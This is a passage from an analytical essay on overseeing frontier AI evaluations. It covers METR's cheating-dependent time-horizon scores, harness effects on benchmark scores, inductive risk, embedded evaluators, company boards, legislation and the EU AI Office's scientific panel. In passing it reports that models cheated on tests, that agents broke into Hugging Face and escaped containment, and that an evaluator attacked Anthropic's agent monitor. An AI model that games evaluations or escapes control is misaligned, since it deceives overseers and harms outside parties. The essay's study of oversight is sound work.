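| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The third estimate is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. METR does not consider "any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

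Suppose a model attempts a sixteen-hour task eight times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs, and 75% if cheating counts as success.

The standard rule treats a model that cheats as if it could not have done the task. That suits an employer who wants to know how often the model, as it behaves now, will do the work honestly. But a model that cheats may have been able to do the task, just as a student who copies an answer may have been able to work it out. The rule can therefore understate what a model can do, which in a safety test is more dangerous than overstating it.

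Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is an attempt to find out what it could do without cheating. This gives the right answer only if the model cheats as readily on tasks it could do as on tasks it could not. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes most of the runs it would otherwise have failed and makes it look too strong. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the estimate is extremely uncertain.

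If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model gets the required result by any route, and the hours no longer reflect how hard the model's route was. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours to do honestly, but the answer is in a badly protected file. A model that opens the file gets credit for 20 hours of work, although a person willing to cheat might have found the file in ten minutes. A bug in METR's software also doesn't show that a bank's network has one like it. I would therefore not read "over 270 hours" as an estimate of hacking ability, even though criminals have no reason to follow the rules. The cheating itself is still a warning.

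All three scores depend on METR catching the cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs and several reviewers check them, but any cheating they miss will usually count as success under every rule. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Other evaluators' results show how much the definition of cheating and the choice of tasks matter. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gave Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan put the model at 4.1%.

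METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores. The conclusion may well be right, but it does not rest on the time horizon, and OpenAI, whose model was under test, supplied the other scores. OpenAI could also have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on its private information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

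### One model, two test harnesses

Scores can vary widely without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the aim themselves. In September 2026 the organisation that runs it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

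ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions. It is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with its own maker's tools. It uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

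The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the other. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high".

OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in the opening lines of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness held Sol back. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

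ARC-AGI-3 does not test for anything dangerous, but evaluators face the same choice of harness when they test for hacking. If customers will get the maker's memory features, a board deciding on release should care most about the score with those features. To find out whether one company's model is more capable than another's, it should compare their scores with the common harness.

### How serious a mistake would be

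The choice of scoring rule or harness depends partly on which mistakes one most wants to avoid, so the test data alone cannot settle it. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. For example, we should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

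Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that such judgements arise well before a scientist accepts a conclusion. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours produces more false alarms but misses fewer cancers. A METR reviewer has much the same problem when it is unclear whether a run involved cheating.

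In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence scientists require but may not take the place of evidence. A reviewer could reasonably be cautious about doubtful runs because missing a dangerous model would be terrible, but wanting OpenAI to fail would not be a legitimate reason.

For a decision about release, the idea can be put in a formula. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm of releasing a dangerous model, and D the cost of needlessly holding back a safe one. The expected cost of releasing the model is p × H. The expected cost of holding it back is (1 − p) × D. Holding back is better when the first is larger than the second, which works out as:

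p > D / (D + H)

Suppose the evaluators put p at 5%. The board should release the model if H is 9 times D, which makes the cut-off 10%, but hold it back if H is 99 times D, which makes the cut-off 1%. At 5%, the decision changes when H is 19 times D. Two board members could agree about every test result and still vote differently because one puts the ratio above 19 and the other puts it below, and another month of testing might not bring them closer.

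A board can also use the formula to see when a dispute over scoring matters. If METR's three rules led to estimates for p of 2%, 5% and 20% (invented numbers), a board with a cut-off of 1% would hold the model back under all three and could ignore the dispute. A board with a cut-off of 10% would release the model under the first two rules but not the third, so it would need to settle the dispute or order a better test.

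In practice, a board can often restrict access instead of choosing between full release and none. H is larger for a model that people have downloaded, because the company cannot recall it, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a 2026 paper, recommends that assessors consider how severe an error is, whether it is reversible, and how its consequences are distributed. Much of D might fall on the developer and its customers, while H could fall on people who never used the model. That is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide how H compares with D.

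### Can evaluators leave values to others?

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists could report how probable each hypothesis was, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave others to weigh the consequences. On this view, METR should estimate p, and a body that answers to the public should supply H and D. This division of labour is attractive, and it would make it harder for evaluators to slip their own caution or optimism into the decision.

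Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for that claim was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that being 5% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence.

I find Douglas's point harder to answer. Before anyone can calculate a probability, somebody has to decide which runs involved cheating, which tasks to include and which curve to fit. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours leaves out some of this uncertainty. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts, so they reflect the luck of which tasks it used, but it keeps the rule about cheating fixed. Under another rule, the estimate is nearly seven times the top of the interval.

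METR published three scores, and evaluators could go further by reporting the result under every reasonable choice. But twelve possible curves, three rules for cheating and the option of leaving out public tasks would already produce 72 time horizons, and somebody would have to choose which of them the board saw. Jeffrey seems right that evaluators should not make the final trade-off, but some of their earlier choices unavoidably depend on values. A lay body can at least tell evaluators in advance which mistake it most wants to avoid, and ask for the alternatives that change the result most.

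### Questions to ask about a score

Barnett and Thiergart list assumptions that they want developers to justify and outside experts to review, which would make such choices visible. For an existing model, the main assumptions concern threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation. Predictions about future models rest on seven assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act.

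Barnett and Thiergart say regulation could stop development if the developer provides no list or if reviewers find the justifications inadequate. They believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would stop a lot of work. A lay body should adopt the rule only if it agrees that H is enormous compared with D. The list would be useful to any board, but it dates from 2024 and has no separate entry for cheating, so a board should add an entry about scoring.

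A non-expert could start with these questions:

1. **What harm is this test supposed to tell us about, and what other routes to it did you consider?** A time horizon based on software tasks says very little about biological weapons.
2. **Could a model fail these tasks and still cause the harm?** The reverse also matters, because success on tidy test tasks may not carry over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. METR's lowest horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, was 11.3 hours.
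3. **What did you do to get the model's best performance, and could a user do more?** The answer should cover the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were off.
4. **Which runs did you reclassify or throw out, and what is the score if you treat them differently?** For Sol, this question would have brought out all three figures.
5. **What does the margin of error leave out?**
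6. **Did you get the comparison figure in the same way?** Anyone who asked this about Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% would have learnt that they came from different harnesses.
7. **What else did you rely on for your conclusion, and who gave it to you?**
8. **When you had to make a judgement call, which mistake were you trying to avoid?** An evaluator may have tried to avoid false alarms when the board was more worried about missing a dangerous model.
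9. **Would any reasonable alternative put the risk on the other side of our cut-off?** If so, the board needs another test or a decision that is safe under both answers.

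## Evaluators inside AI companies, and the boards they report to

Overseers can question an evaluator and check the answers more easily when they are close to the model and the people who built it. The closest thing to oversight of frontier evaluations today is a small number of independent evaluators who work temporarily inside the companies, and the company boards that may hear their findings. In an embedded assessment, these evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

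The main argument for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies is that tests of a finished model can come too late. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught this, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Much also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it.

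### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within a day. METR published an account that month and drew on the findings in a wider risk report in May. The May report leaves out some supporting context and does not mark each omission. Charnock and colleagues also found no sign of an agreed procedure in case Anthropic declined to fix something.

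The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though its team used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The evaluators read or analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers, or search the company's infrastructure themselves, so they had to request data and work with what OpenAI gave them. Three people could not analyse that much data, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

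OpenAI and the evaluators had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions left out several things a regulator would want to know, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would be enough. In July, METR had proposed a much broader kind of investigation that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months.

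The evaluators were originally due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 records, around a fifth of the number they eventually saw. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it did not have to offer them, and a report based on the first batch might have looked just as authoritative to a lay reader.

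OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted over a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. In a footnote, METR admits that its staff knew that what they wrote might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR says this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

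### What followed the September promises

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host an outside review team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a three-tier system with only METR in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without the company's approval, but those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need it.

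OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team whose size is public. Apollo's terms at OpenAI differ from METR's at Anthropic in ways that matter to readers of the results. The comparison below draws on both companies' announcements, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

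| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with "ongoing access" promised | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
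| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | What kind of material it was, and whether removing it was justified | How it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

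Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

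Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms, because the assessors appear to need permission to speak to most staff, and few employees do.

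Conversations with staff matter because employees know which safeguards work badly and which questions nobody has asked. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That fear would make interviews less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

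Anthropic's arrangements also have a weakness. Its first embedded evaluator will be the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

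### Where the findings go

An evaluator who finds something serious needs to reach a person who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating findings in three stages. Findings would first go to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, the most serious concerns would go to a government body if the company's own bodies had failed to deal with them. The recommendation is sensible, but how well the second stage works depends on the oversight body's members and their powers.

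OpenAI's committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board chooses its members. In late 2025 the committee had four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the NSA; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The committee can require extra safeguards and halt a release. That power became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under these commitments, Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the for-profit company's. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed. He would not say whether it had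 ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential.

The trust at Anthropic works more indirectly. Its trustees own no shares, and their main power is to elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. If they objected to a release, they would have to work through those directors. Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023, and trustees elect their successors. The first five included the head of the research organisation RAND, the leaders of two global health organisations and one AI alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's publicly known decisions are mostly appointments. In 2025, for example, it appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as a director.

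These bodies resemble lay bodies. A retired general or the head of a health charity reading METR's report is in much the same position as a senator. Members of these bodies have the advantage that they can ask the company for documents. But they do not answer to anyone outside the company as a senator answers to voters, and the public cannot learn from their reasoning unless they publish it.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

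On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra reaching the Critical level for hacking, the higher of the company's two thresholds. It declared on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

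Under its Preparedness Framework of 2025, OpenAI will halt development of a model that crosses the highest threshold, Critical, only until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Such a model need not stay in the laboratory. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether Astra was as dangerous as the threshold describes, and whether the safeguards reduced the danger enough. It wrote the threshold and made both judgements, on evidence that it had gathered or commissioned.

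The policy is fairly clear about who decides. An internal group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can intervene. Because the committee works in confidence, outsiders have little way to find out whether its members questioned Astra's release or changed the terms of that release.

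OpenAI also decided how to weigh the possible harm against the drawbacks of delay. Releasing the model with restricted access may well have been a good decision. But some of the remaining harm would fall on people who run or depend on hospitals, banks and power stations, and nobody represented them when the company decided how much harm was acceptable.

Several outsiders could have objected, though none had a settled right to stop the release. A team from METR and Redwood was at OpenAI's offices until 16 August, but its agreement covered the Hugging Face attack and explicitly excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Under the executive order of June 2026, a developer may give the government early access to a model, but the order does not create a licence that officials could refuse. The Commerce Department could still restrict access, as it had with Anthropic's models, but it had done so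 in a hurry and without an agreed way to check the evidence. Customers, rival laboratories and journalists could complain. They had nearly four weeks' warning that Astra might be Critical, but the release began only two days after OpenAI found that it was.

### What law and the White House accord add

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Charnock and colleagues. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, such audits assess whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. A company whose framework requires little could therefore pass easily, and many published policies require little.

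The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would go further by requiring developers to retain a private auditor, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for regular audits. The auditor would judge whether the company's measures against catastrophic risks were adequate and, if not, describe what it should do differently. The draft does not oblige the company to comply, but a member of Trahan's staff told Transformer that the final bill would. In exchange, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer doubted that it would pass Congress.

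An auditor who judges whether safeguards are adequate has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because no safeguard removes all of it. If Congress doesn't define the acceptable level and makes the auditor's view binding, the most important value judgement will pass from a private company to a private auditor. That would still be an improvement if the auditor had less to gain from a release. But an elected legislature could set the level itself and leave the auditor to check whether a company meets it.

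Two California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm. This would give companies a reason to seek scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposes a public register of AI auditors, rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct. The register would give a lay board somewhere to look up complaints, though a listing would not show that an auditor is competent.

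In late September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reported that President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it as a reason for the November assessments, according to ITPro. But it leaves the companies to decide who the evaluators are, what they see and what happens if they object.

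### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a simple test for arrangements like these. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit it while that can still change the outcome. These people must also be accountable for failing to act when they should. The paper asks every developer, funder, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

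1. Which people within the organisation have the power to refuse, and who takes responsibility for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they think it is wrong?
3. If AI systems come to build new ones too quickly for people to check the work, what will happen then?

Rosenbacke and colleagues count a response as an answer only if it meets four requirements. It must name a person who owns the decision, because naming a committee or a job title makes it too easy to avoid responsibility. It must give the date the arrangement took effect or will take effect. It must include a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it must identify a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has.

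OpenAI partly answers the first question. Its policy gives the final decision to the chief executive, and the power of Kolter's committee to halt a release has had a public basis since 2025. But Kolter refuses to discuss past decisions, so the public doesn't know how often, if ever, the committee has used that power. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its safety policy, but the trust's influence on a particular release is harder to trace to any one person.

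METR's position at Anthropic is the best available answer to the second question because it has a date, a team of known size and a right to publish disagreement. But METR cannot stop anything, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think the same is true of outsiders at most laboratories, who can "ask, warn or publish".

The third question concerns time, which already seemed short in the work at OpenAI. Three people had six days to understand the actions of more than a thousand agents, and could do it only by relying on other AI agents whose mistakes they could not always catch. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each system takes to build and how long it takes to check. A board could use these two figures without technical training. If building took weeks and a proper investigation took months, the board would know that it was approving models that nobody had finished checking.

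The test has limits. Naming one person can turn a failure of the whole company into a search for someone to blame, and it may make that person too cautious. The paper acknowledges this danger, comparing such a person to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. It proposes that reviewers judge how someone made a decision, whatever the outcome. Its evidence that modest beginnings can grow comes from fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and second signatures, almost all of which began as a single rule. Such a collection is less likely to include arrangements that began small and then faded, so it doesn't show how often a voluntary start leads to anything stronger.

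### The case for leaving it to the companies

The companies can defend private governance on three grounds. Some evidence about safety would help attackers or competitors, so the companies cannot publish all of it. Anthropic's solution is to show it to independent evaluators, who then give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Private agreements are also quick. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and few legislatures could have arranged that. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Finally, companies may cooperate more freely when they do not expect punishment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a direct line from evaluators to the government could make developers less willing to let them in.

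These are good reasons to keep embedded assessments, and to start them without waiting for a perfect law, but they do not show that the companies should set the terms or have the last word. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which permanent inspectors work inside the largest institutions. But bank inspectors work for the state. So do the inspectors at American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, and no American plant may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. These industries handle sensitive information without letting the inspected company choose its inspectors. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding later. This supports the companies' claim to be making a start, and suggests that their arrangements should become binding too.

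Critics quoted by CNBC say that letting AI companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. Conflicts of interest are one part of the problem. Even with full access and no such conflicts, METR could only give its opinion of how dangerous a model was. It has no mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept, and neither does Kolter's committee or Anthropic's trust. State attorneys general helped secure the committee's powers, but they do not attend its meetings or approve its decisions. Some proposals would fill this gap by placing a body of citizens above the evaluators.

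A smaller change could come sooner. Charnock and colleagues suggest that when a company fails to deal with a very serious finding, the evaluator should send a largely unredacted report to a government body named in advance. The body would need staff who could understand the report and the power to delay the model's release while they read it. Otherwise the company could release the model before the body understood the finding.

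## Expert panels that advise governments: the European Union and the United Nations

The European Union already has something like the government body to which Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to send their most serious findings. Its 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information about the most capable models, test them and restrict their sale. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* A panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. The panel cannot act on an alert itself, so the Commission, which politicians lead, decides whether to do so.

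### Sixty experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. The Commission chooses up to 60 members after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. If enough qualified people apply, the panel should include one to three nationals from each member state and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. Expertise in fundamental rights counts as well as technical skill, so lawyers can join, but people without relevant expertise cannot.

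The call for members closed in September 2025, and the European Commission announced all 60 on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). The Commission says most of them work in academia. Its list includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, two Americans and a Chinese national. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, chairs the panel.

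Members serve in a personal capacity. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare anything that others might reasonably see as compromising their independence, including the circumstances of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

The rules are harder to apply to people from evaluation organisations. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to work inside OpenAI. The regulation restricts contracts between an expert and a provider, but does not specify how to treat a contract between the provider and the expert's organisation. The Commission can keep members off particular tasks because of a possible conflict of interest, which seems sensible for questions about OpenAI. Excluding such people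 altogether would leave the panel without some of the few experts who have tested frontier models themselves.

The panel also depends on the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's own research centre provide its secretariat. The Commission decides which members do each task, after consulting the chair, and pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but without pay. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with interested groups, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded.

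### What happens to an alert

Suppose several members suspect that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals across Europe. An alert would go through these steps:

1. **Grounds.** According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" one of two things. The first is that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union, as the hospital case might. The second is that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
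2. **Evidence.** The panel can use what its members already know, or ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. For such a request, a third of the members (20 of the present 60) must authorise the rapporteur, the member leading the task. The rapporteur must show that the work is impossible without the documents. The AI Office may refuse, but has to give the panel its reasons.
3. **Vote.** A majority of all members, at least 31, must support the alert.
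4. **Content.** The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and explain why the panel is worried. Members can add anything else they consider relevant.
5. **Assessment.** The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It can ask for more information before it decides, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
6. **Outcome.** The office either starts to use the Commission's powers, after informing a board of member states' representatives, or closes the alert. If it goes ahead, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission.

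At the second step, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, of whom there are normally two, may read documents obtained from the developer. If the alert relied on those documents, most of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust three colleagues. Hardwig would not consider that irrational, provided the three had looked at the right evidence. But a large majority for an alert could then rest on the judgement of very few people.

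The last step is weak because the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but has no duty to do more than assess it. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses to give the panel documents, but not when it closes an alert, and the office need not consult a commissioner before closing one. Officials could therefore drop a warning from 31 experts without any elected or politically appointed person considering it.

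### Powers that stay with the Commission

The Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, the AI Office may test the model after consulting the member states' board. The other ground for a test is to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts for the test, including members of the panel, and to ask for access to the model and its source code.

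If a test raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses, or that withholds information or access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales.

The Commission may use all these powers without waiting for an alert. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so releasing one before the AI Office has finished testing it is not in itself a breach.

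### The first use of the powers

The panel had existed for about six weeks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Commission could not enforce these parts of the Act until 2 August. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about models that had escaped human control. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the members the Commission had sent its first demands for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

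On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen said they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for any reporting system, because a company can only report the incidents it has noticed.

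The panel contributed to these questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. At that meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, hacking and other risks. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. So far, the panel seems to have had its influence by helping officials decide what to ask.

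In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Any proceedings would face a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act has exemptions for research. According to Constantin, some lawyers think these exemptions cover testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, also say that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.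 Bloomberg's sources suggest another route, treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the most worrying evidence about a model may appear before the Commission has the power to act on it.

Even clear legal powers would not guarantee access. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export order of June, and an unnamed EU official acknowledged to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that this could happen again. The AI Office has 125 staff for the whole Act, so it would also struggle to match the developers' effort on elicitation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' computing power figures and evaluation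 results.

### Whom the Commission answers to

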